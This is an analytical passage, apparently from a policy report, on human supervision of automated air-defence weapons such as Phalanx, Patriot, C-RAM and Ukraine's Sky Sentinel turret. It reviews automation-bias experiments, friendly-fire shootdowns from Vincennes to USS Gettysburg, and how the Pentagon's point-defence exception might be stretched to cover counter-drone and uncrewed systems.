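The four-second figure holds only if the operator can see evidence of a mistake as soon as the target appears. Complex failures can take far longer to understand. Scharre recounts that in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A gun crew has an easier task because it can stop firing without finding the cause, but someone still has to suspect that something is wrong.

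Whether this weapon meets the Pentagon's standard depends on what its first shot might hit. A navy might accept losing one friendly drone, but not an airliner. The same gun and operator could meet the standard in an empty sea and fail it under a busy air route. Training might shorten the four seconds slightly, but to make a veto possible, the navy would have to display the target earlier or delay the shot.

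### The damage a faulty weapon can do

Scharre measures this risk by "damage potential", the damage a faulty system could do before a human operator can correct it. It depends on the weapon's destructiveness, rate of fire, ammunition supply and range, on what it targets, and on how long the correction takes. A weapon that makes fewer errors than a person can still be more dangerous if it repeats each error many times before anyone stops it.

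Phalanx's short range and small magazine limit the damage it can do. If a fault made the gun treat every aircraft as a missile, it could fire six full three-second bursts and most of a seventh before running out of ammunition. An operator who stopped it after the first burst would be too late to prevent the first mistake, but would prevent most of the possible damage. Patriot missiles reach much further, so a similar fault could endanger many more aircraft.

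Scharre also wants militaries to add up the damage that all weapons of the same type could do, because weapons running the same software share its faults. A faulty update might cause twenty guns to make the same mistake at the same moment, which is unlikely with twenty human operators.

Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, because the pause keeps one error from leading straight to the next. A supervisor who can only intervene offers less protection. Scharre writes that the ability to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at high speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control".

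His preferred model is C-RAM. Its computer marks zones around friendly aircraft where the gun must not fire. A former operator whom Scharre quotes says a person checks each target and presses a button to authorise the shot. That conflicts with P. W. Singer's account, in which the operator has half a second to veto. Practice may have differed between units or over time.

Damage potential excludes the harm from stopping a weapon that is working properly. If an operator wrongly halts a gun as a missile approaches, the ship may be lost even though the gun's damage potential was low. Scharre deals with military value separately. A navy designing a stop procedure has to consider both the risk of stopping a working weapon and the risk of failing to stop a malfunctioning one.

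### Experiments on supervision

A supervisor could accept a wrong target because of automation bias or stop a correct engagement because of distrust. Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022.

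When the algorithm was wrong about an easier picture, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues also report lower rates of 3.9% and 9%, but these are shares of a larger set of rounds, including some in which the algorithm's advice was correct.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. Those figures are probably too high. They say they selected rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet rounds they analysed almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm already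 agreed. In those rounds, a cadet who kept a correct answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

The test also resembles approving a shot more than supervising an automatic gun, because nothing fired if a cadet did nothing. Its design could not measure whether people notice a problem that the system fails to flag. Other experiments give supervisors more time than point defence would. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing simulated drone flights heard a warning, watched for another ten seconds, and then had up to seven seconds to choose one of the actions or reject them all.

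An older experiment, described in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), comes closer to the task of supervising a weapon. Twelve people managed four simulated armed drones in two 30-minute sessions, with three people at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, "management by exception", the computer went ahead unless the operator objected. This group did best on several measures, including how long drones waited for attention, but mistakenly destroyed more friendly targets.

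Each group had only three people, so the result cannot show how large that effect would be in a real crew. It does show that a faster system can score better on most measures while making more of the errors that matter most. Across all groups, operators' failure to realise that a drone needed attention caused 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, though each session lasted only half an hour.

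Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. They report that operators in the field typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time. The more experienced interviewees recognised that attention can fade over long periods and that crews may then rely more on the automation.

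The interviewees also ranked eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with eight as the worst. Incomplete understanding of the system averaged 6.9, and automation bias averaged 3.0. Many soldiers said their training had taught them not to accept the system's firing recommendations blindly. The Army's air-defence technicians, who know the system best, were more worried about automation bias. Incomplete understanding can also contribute to automation bias, because an operator who doesn't know how a fault affects the radar has little reason to doubt a wrong label.

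Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias in trained crews. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used paid online workers with no stake in the answers. A Patriot crew has expertise and a strong reason to care, but the findings on experts may not apply to it, because watching a quiet screen all night is a different job from judging recommendations one by one.

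A weapon's past performance also affects trust. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A gun that has worked well for years may therefore get the least scrutiny. Reputation can affect trust even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when experimenters described the source of the advice as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, although the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random.

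False alarms could have the opposite effect, leading operators to ignore alerts or stop a weapon that is responding correctly. Direct evidence from air-defence crews is hard to find. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (2024) used a simulated monitoring system with alerts at least five seconds apart and reliability set at 50%, 70%, 80% or 90%. That score combines missed threats and false alarms. For a weapon's crew, the two need separate figures, because misses give operators a reason to watch the screen more closely, while false alarms give them a reason to doubt the alerts.

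### Errors under manual control

People make serious mistakes without automation too. In Kahn and colleagues' practice rounds, cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft, even with no time limit and feedback after each answer. The study also cites the crew of USS Vincennes, who rejected correct information from Aegis before shooting down an airliner in 1988. One of Patriot's mistaken shootdowns in 2003 happened in a mode that required human approval, and Scharre notes that the operator gave it.

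Scharre uses chess to show how time pressure can remove the benefit of human judgement. Teams of people and computers once played better than computers alone, but he wrote in 2016 that the human added nothing, and could do harm, when a player had only 30 to 60 seconds per move. An officer supervising a close-in gun may have less time than that, especially against a supersonic missile.

A supervisor is most likely to improve on the machine when they have information the machine lacks. A chess computer has complete information about the board, but a gun's computer may have no data showing that a helicopter is returning early. Even a slow supervisor can help after a wrong shot, because the crew may learn by radio that the shot hit a friendly aircraft while the weapon still classifies the engagement as a success.

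### Training, displays and active tasks

Training can better prepare operators to intervene. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) tested this with 60 people who worked with an AI agent on a fast-paced surveillance task. Some read documentation about the agent, some practised with it, and the rest had no preparation. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated strategies faster than the rest. Those who had practised were more willing to try different control modes but reported understanding the agent's internal workings less well, so the study recommends combining the two methods.

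Drzymala and colleagues likewise want Patriot crews to learn both which buttons to press and why the system behaves as it does. They did not test their proposals, and they warn that vigilance is hard to train because soldiers seldom keep long watches before they deploy. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training essential but "not a panacea", because automation has left operators with a small but extremely difficult role.

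More information does not always make a display better. In the drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, one version of the display predicted when operators would be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce the work. Its users performed worst, because they tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones instead of dealing with the next few minutes. For a gun crew, a countdown to firing beside each target would probably be more useful than a detailed forecast.

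The stop control should also be easy to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Annotating data is far less stressful than defending a ship, but the result is a good reason not to put the stop command behind several menus.

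Another remedy is to give supervisors more to do. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) used a simulator that could return tasks to controllers when their vigilance dropped. In the less automated setting, controllers accepted aircraft into their sector by hand, and the screen highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles (12 seconds at 450 knots) since they last looked at it.

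A reminder after 12 seconds might still be in time against a subsonic missile, but a supersonic one leaves only 17 seconds between detection by Phalanx's radar and opening fire. Returning tasks to the crew during an attack would also give them more work when they had the least time. A navy could instead return tasks on quiet watches, for example by having operators identify passing aircraft before seeing the computer's answer.

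## Accidents with supervised air-defence weapons

Experiments can only approximate what a crew does when it believes a missile is coming. Investigations of mistaken shootdowns provide more realistic evidence, but in most of the well-documented cases a person ordered the shot. Those cases show how well people check a computer's information under pressure, but they are not evidence about weapons that fire by themselves.

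### Patriot and the British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, Kuwait time, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification challenge, got no reply and launched.

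The computer's criteria were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The lack of a transponder reply also counted towards the hostile label. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. This fault made the computer more likely to classify the jet as a missile and left the operators with nothing to contradict that label.

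Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without direct links, not that the Patriot fired by itself.

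According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the unit had hit a real ballistic missile the day before. *Lessons learned*, an article on the Australian Army site The Cove, puts the time from misclassification to destruction at three minutes. The interceptor's flight explains little of the difference, since it would take 25 seconds to cover 25 km at an assumed 1,000 metres per second.

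On either figure, the crew had time to approve the shot, and they did, but they had no reason to doubt the computer's label. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. Gubrud and Altmann's proposed duty to delay firing until safety requires it might therefore have saved the aircraft, though the same delay could have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

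### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and, as Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports, bombed a radar. Nobody died. The incident shows that merely tracking a friendly aircraft can be dangerous, but it provides no evidence about automatic fire because the Patriot never fired.

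On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Military investigators found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary came out more than 20 months after the shootdown but gave no more detail.

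Hawley's account of the mistaken order to bring launchers to ready supplies some of that missing information. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this incident is the clearest case here of supervised automatic fire killing someone.

Requiring approval for each shot would have given the crews a chance to prevent the accident, but perhaps only a small one, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had approved its shot on similar information. The crews did have reason to doubt that information. A reporter with the Patriot units, whom Bode and Watts quote, said the screens showed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles and sometimes showed missiles that did not exist.

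### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success". The board was much more critical of its handling of friendly aircraft. The encrypted identification system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot also exchanged too little information with other radars and aircraft, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

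The board thought that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was wrong for this war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The Army had already admitted, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to track other aircraft "atrophy".

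Patriot made only 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) shot down friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, the rate is about one in 20,000. The 18% is more useful for deciding whether a person should approve each shot, because it is the share of engagements in which a good human check could have made a difference. Eleven engagements are too few to predict the rate in another war, though, especially one with fewer friendly aircraft.

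### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain decided to fire, so the engagement was not automatic. Bode and Watts reconstruct the decision from the Pentagon's investigation and later studies. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and sent warnings, probably on channels that the airliner's pilot was not monitoring. The captain decided to fire only four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

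During those minutes the captain received a report that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. Aegis may have caused part of the confusion. It had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 now belonged to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and the officer who should have checked the altitude did not.

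Pentagon investigators concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". That may be true, but a design that reassigns a number without clearly showing the change makes mistakes more likely. The crew were also under fire for the first time, and some senior members were unfamiliar with the system.

The frigate USS Sides was nearby and had the same radar data, but its captain did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. Specialists aboard Sides identified the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the moment Vincennes launched. The information was therefore good enough for a crew to make the right decision, though the crew of Sides was not distracted by a gunboat battle.

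### Phalanx

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was reportedly in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit Missouri, but nobody died. A supervisor would have had little chance of stopping the burst in time. The accident also complicates Scharre and Horowitz's view that the automatic release of chaff raises few concerns, because the chaff, though harmless itself, drew another ship's fire.

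In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 that was towing a target for the ship's gunnery practice. Both crew members ejected and survived. An officer had reportedly given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear of the gun's engagement area, and the gun tracked the aircraft instead of the target. Human and mechanical error both contributed to the accident, but waiting until the aircraft had left that area would have prevented it without any improvement to the gun.

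### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to shoot, so this case is not evidence about automatic fire either.

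Houthi drones and cruise missiles had attacked the ships that night, and the crew mistook the jets for more of them. The ship's identification system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

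Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The crew targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The procedure for stopping failed even though a person controlled each launch. If the ship had been firing automatically at everything it misidentified, a five-minute delay would have endangered every jet in range.

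U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means subordinates speaking up when a commander is about to make a mistake. Gettysburg, the cruiser, had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

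### Other airliners and the 2026 war

Bode and Watts also examine two airliners destroyed by Russian-made air-defence missiles. A missile from a Buk system shot down one of them, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently working without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it. It is still uncertain how much of the engagement was automatic.

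Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, hours after it had attacked bases housing American troops. Iranian commanders had warned their crews to expect cruise missiles. The operator of a Tor-M1 launcher tried to ask for permission to fire but could not get through, had about ten seconds to decide, and fired. Bode and Watts infer that the launcher was in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to fit the computer's criteria. Their inference is plausible but unconfirmed. If the launcher was in manual mode, a rule against firing without a superior's approval would have saved the airliner, provided the operator obeyed it.

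On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan after Russian missiles damaged it near Grozny, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had fired two missiles at Ukrainian drones and that the missiles had exploded a few metres from the aircraft, according to Dawn's *Putin admits Russian role in 2024 crash of Azerbaijani jet*. Azerbaijani media have identified the launcher as a Pantsir-S. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau* (2025) mentions a leaked note in which a Russian captain apparently took responsibility for passing on the order to shoot down the flight, which would mean, if the note is genuine, that people ordered the launch.

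During the war with Iran, an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people on 9 March 2026. American and Bahraini officials blamed an Iranian drone. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair assess with "moderate-to-high confidence" that a US-operated Patriot interceptor passed over the area, and they attribute most of the damage to its explosion. Airwars records Bahrain's version, in which the interceptor hit a drone and both blew up in the air. Both accounts describe a danger to people on the ground, rather than a friendly aircraft mistaken for an enemy. No public account establishes which mode the battery was in.

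Two other incidents in that war probably don't belong in this record. The US military first attributed the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was the suspected cause. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the loss of an American F-16 on 4 December to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft.

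### The causes compared

Most of the accidents had several causes. The table gives the main ones and separates shots that people ordered from automatic fire.

| Accident | Who or what fired | Deaths | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Captain's order | 290 | Crew misread correct data; confusing track numbers |
| USS Missouri, 1991 | Phalanx, reportedly by itself | 0 | Machine misclassified chaff |
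| US A-6, 1996 | Phalanx, after an officer's early order | 0 | Procedure error; gun tracked the wrong object |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew | 2 | Machine misclassification; failed identification; over-trust |
| US F-16, 2003 | The F-16's pilot; Patriot did not fire | 0 | Patriot tracked a friendly jet; pilot misidentified the battery |
| US F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot, by itself | 1 | Machine misclassification; mode error |
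| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk launcher; mode unclear | 298 | Probable human misidentification |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Tor operator, probably in manual mode | 176 | Human misidentification; failed communications |
| US F/A-18, 2024 | Captain's order | 0 | Failed identification and data link; poor teamwork |
| Azerbaijan Airlines, 2024 | Reportedly an officer's order | 38 | Unclear |

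Judging by these accidents, human approval is a weak safeguard when the operator has only the computer's label to go on or misreads what the computer shows. Automatic fire accounts for fewer deaths, but this does not show that it is safer, because crews may use it less often, or mainly at sea and against missiles, where fewer airliners are at risk.

Bode and Watts object to blaming such accidents on "human error", arguing that the person at the console often takes the blame for design faults. The Tornado case supports their argument well, since a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training made the decision. Their argument fits the Gettysburg case less well, because the Navy's investigators concluded that the captain had enough information to avoid the mistake.

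Bode and Watts conclude more broadly that human control over air defence has in some situations become "meaningless", and that this has quietly shaped what militaries consider acceptable. Their case studies of failures can show how control breaks down but not how often, because Bode and Watts did not compare the failures with engagements in which an operator correctly stopped the weapon.

### Successes and missing cases

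Air-defence crews have also saved many lives. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to defend. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes, based on evidence from other sensors, and the ninth as a probable success. According to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, crews did not fire at six other missiles because of where those missiles were expected to land.

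Claims of success also need checking. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the share below 9%. Bode and Watts explain that the official count included cases where the interceptor exploded near a Scud without necessarily destroying it.

Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet for about an hour, but the captain decided not to engage, and the ship's Phalanx was reportedly on standby. The US Navy then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to shoot, and the captain of Vincennes was under those looser rules a year later.

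When a supervisor stops a wrong shot, nothing is destroyed and the event seldom appears in a public report. Near misses can also go unreported. The public learned that Gettysburg had targeted a third jet because investigators were already examining the other two. Successful automatic fire is just as hard to count. By the time of the Gettysburg accident, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, but the Navy has not published how many of the resulting interceptions a person approved. Without those figures, nobody outside the military can tell whether automatic fire produces more errors per engagement than human approval does.

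### What changed afterwards

The Vincennes shootdown led to a seven-year research project and to changes in the Aegis displays that removed some obvious sources of error. Other manufacturers have also given operators better information. Bode and Watts cite a statement by Thales that an infrared camera lets operators of its Crotale air-defence system see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

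After the Tornado shootdown, the British inquiry recommended closer coordination between air-route planners and those running operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft's identification system should be checked after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits should warn the crew if the system fails. By May 2004 the RAF was introducing these measures.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, and creating protected corridors for returning aircraft. The changes to operations were less thorough. Crews had to get Air Force permission to fire, and their training became slightly longer, but Bode and Watts report that its content did not change substantially. The military therefore added an approval step without doing much to help operators judge whether the computer was right.

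Faulty identification and poor information-sharing, which the board had stressed in 2005, both contributed to the Gettysburg accident 19 years later. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. It relieved Gettysburg's captain in January 2025 but has not disclosed the other disciplinary measures. The public version of the report omits many of the investigators' conclusions.

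## How the exception could swallow the rule

Critics fear that the exception could come to cover most of the weapons that the drafters of human-control rules wanted to control. Governments could broaden its wording, as the Pentagon did in 2023, or keep the wording and stretch what counts as "defence", "supervision" or a permitted target. Counter-drone weapons now put the most pressure on the exception, because militaries want them quickly, in large numbers and often close to civilians.

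### Counter-drone weapons

Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. That is about 230 a day, far too many to stop with scarce air-defence missiles. One of Ukraine's cheaper defences is Sky Sentinel, a heavy machine-gun turret that costs about $150,000. It was in early combat tests in May 2025. By October 2026, more than 12 were protecting Kyiv and another eight were due in the surrounding region, according to UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform. *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the turrets had by then hit some of Russia's new jet-powered drones, which are too fast for most of Ukraine's interceptor drones to catch.

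Sky Sentinel works much like a small Phalanx. Radar data direct the turret towards an object, and a camera picks it up. The software has to distinguish a drone from a bird, then follow the drone, estimate its speed and path, allow for wind and aim ahead of it. An operator monitors the system.

It is less clear who decides to fire. *Sky Sentinel* (Serowik, 2026), a US Army paper, describes the turret as detecting, tracking and engaging threats autonomously. The turret is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if it fires unless the operator stops it, but semi-autonomous if the operator orders each burst, however much of the aiming the software does. A Ukrainian air force spokesperson said on national television that AI had "eliminated human error", but that can be true only of the aiming, since a turret can aim perfectly at the wrong aircraft.

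Friendly aircraft may well be nearby. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds* describes the Khyzhak, another AI-guided gun, which Ukraine has mounted on a helicopter to chase Shaheds, the propeller-driven drones that make up much of Russia's attacks. A helicopter chasing a drone towards Kyiv could end up close to the turrets' target.

The Kyiv turrets provide local defence. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) cites an air force reserve officer who says the turrets hit jet drones on final approach. But they operate around a city, and the ICRC wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether. Automatic fire over Kyiv would break that proposed limit, even though a drone that gets past the guns may kill people in the same streets. If an operator approved each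 target, the turret would fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and the limit would not apply.

Whether the operator has time for that depends on how much warning they get. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster drones can cut the time Ukraine's mobile gun teams have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Speed alone cannot explain a tenfold drop, because if the slower drone flew at 50 metres per second, the faster one would have to fly at 500, well above the speed of sound. So the six seconds are probably a worst case that includes late detection. A turret with a radar feed may get more warning, and its operator could approve a target before it came within range.

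Interceptor drones, which fly out to meet the attacker, leave more of the decision to a person than their publicity suggests. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, reports that a new model automates 95% of the interception and has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. But InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) quotes Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that the operator chooses the target and launches the drone with one click. The drone then flies to the target, recognises it and homes in. Choosing the target is in the remaining 5%, so in the Pentagon's terms the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon and doesn't need the point-defence exception. The weak point is the end of the flight, when the software could lock on to an aircraft that nobody selected.

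| Weapon | Local defence? | Supervised? |
|---|---|---|
| Sky Sentinel near Kyiv | Yes | Yes, though it is unclear whether the operator must order each burst |
| One-click interceptor drone | Depends on how far it flies | A person selects each target, so it doesn't need the exception |
| Khyzhak on a helicopter | Doubtful, because the helicopter goes looking for drones | Probably, by the crew |

Other defenders are not soldiers. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Delivery Giant Built Its Own Air Defense* reports that Nova Poshta, a Ukrainian delivery company, has its own air defence and says it has shot down Shahed drones. This does not show that the company's weapons fire automatically, but a human-control rule written only for armed forces might not cover such a company.

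The United States is moving in the same direction. Serowik recommends that the Army adopt cheap automated point defences like Sky Sentinel. Vincent (2026) reports in *Northcom's next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area* that the US command that defends North America is taking its counter-drone tests into a built-up area.

A point-defence gun could hit every drone it aimed at and still injure people with the wreckage. Testing is supposed to prevent any "unintended engagement", but Human Rights Watch points out that the Pentagon's 2023 directive narrowed that term. It used to cover force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target. It now covers force "against" them, which may leave out harm from falling debris. A Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the definition, but the new wording does not clearly do so.

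Hegseth's counter-drone memo of autumn 2026 adds pressure to field such weapons quickly. Vincent reports that it covers critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States as well as military bases, and that it aims to cut the approval time for tested software from months to days or weeks. Hegseth wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions".

As Vincent describes it, the memo does not redefine "local defense" or supervision, so Directive 3000.09 still governs both. The memo is likely to affect the exception indirectly. An official who refuses a request must report a "risk of inaction", as Vincent notes, but one who approves a doubtful request doesn't have to file a similar report.

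### From a crewed ship to an attacking drone

The Pentagon's exemption originally covered crewed platforms and staffed bases. In 2023 the department extended it to networked defence and to uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, argued to Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it under the clause on uncrewed vehicles. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon for protection. If the dog wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without any senior official having approved the weapon.

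An army could also deliberately send the robot dog where the enemy will shoot at it. If the cannon only returns fire, every shot it takes is defensive, even though the mission is an attack. The same could happen at sea. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. There is no sign that the Pentagon plans to exempt them as self-defending vessels, but it could cite the clause to justify doing so.

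Breaking Defense also reads the change on networked defence as letting a weapon keep firing after it loses contact with a distant supervisor, but this reading goes too far. The clause allows distance between the weapon and the base it protects, but the operator must still be able to stop the weapon in time, even when communications fail. A launcher that kept firing alone would hardly meet that requirement.

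Supporters of the clause can answer Kallenborn that "defending", in its ordinary sense, doesn't include provoking a fight. They can also argue that without the clause, an enemy could jam a drone boat's radio link and then destroy the boat unopposed. Their answer works well against deliberate provocation, but it is less convincing for a drone that patrols near the enemy every day and regularly comes under fire, because it is hard to say when its patrol becomes an attack. The Pentagon could remove most of this difficulty by limiting the exception for uncrewed vessels to local defence and intercepting attacks, as it does for crewed ships.

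### From missiles to launchers

Drones are easy to add to the list of targets because nobody is aboard. The tanks Kallenborn discusses are harder to add because they have crews, even though they count as materiel. The exemption has always allowed crewed materiel as a target, so the target class as written has not grown since 2012.

The exception covers only interception, so it does not include an autonomous missile that searches for and attacks launchers. A commander could still describe such a missile as protecting the fleet, since destroying a launcher before it fires may be the better defence when an incoming missile would leave only seconds to react. But a government that wanted to include attacks on launchers would have to change the text or openly misread it.

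The ICRC cites the development of offensive loitering munitions as an example of looser limits on targets, but that trend doesn't depend on an exception for point defence. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence reported that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike targets by itself without a radio link. No binding rule prohibited this, so Russia didn't need to label the drone defensive.

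### From the perimeter to the border

In December 2025 Hegseth signed guidance that lets US commanders act against drones across a wider protective area. They no longer have to wait until a drone reaches the boundary of their base, Executive Gov reports. The head of the counter-drone task force explained that a drone can spy on a base without crossing the fence.

The guidance is sensible, but it treats "defence" more broadly than the exemption does. A drone that is only filming has not attacked anyone, so a gun that shot it down automatically would not be intercepting an attack. The guidance doesn't require automatic fire, and a commander can order the shot or jam the drone instead. The two policies conflict only if someone assumes that permission to stop a drone includes permission to shoot it down automatically.

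Sentry guns, which are fixed guns that watch a fence or a border for people, take the idea of defending a place furthest. Israel and South Korea have both developed them. Like Phalanx, a sentry gun stays in one place, protects what is behind it and can have a supervisor. But it targets people, who may be enemy soldiers but may also be farmers, refugees or people trying to surrender.

The Pentagon's exemption covers only weapons used against materiel targets, which excludes guns that fire at people. The condition that an attack be time-critical would exclude most of these guns anyway. A person running at five metres per second needs 100 seconds to cover 500 metres, which gives a guard ample time to look at the camera picture and decide whether to fire.

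Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey contains some evidence that buyers don't always want less human control. The South Korean company DoDAAM first designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to work by itself. Prospective users worried about mistakes, and the company then added modes in which a person must approve the shot or can override the gun.

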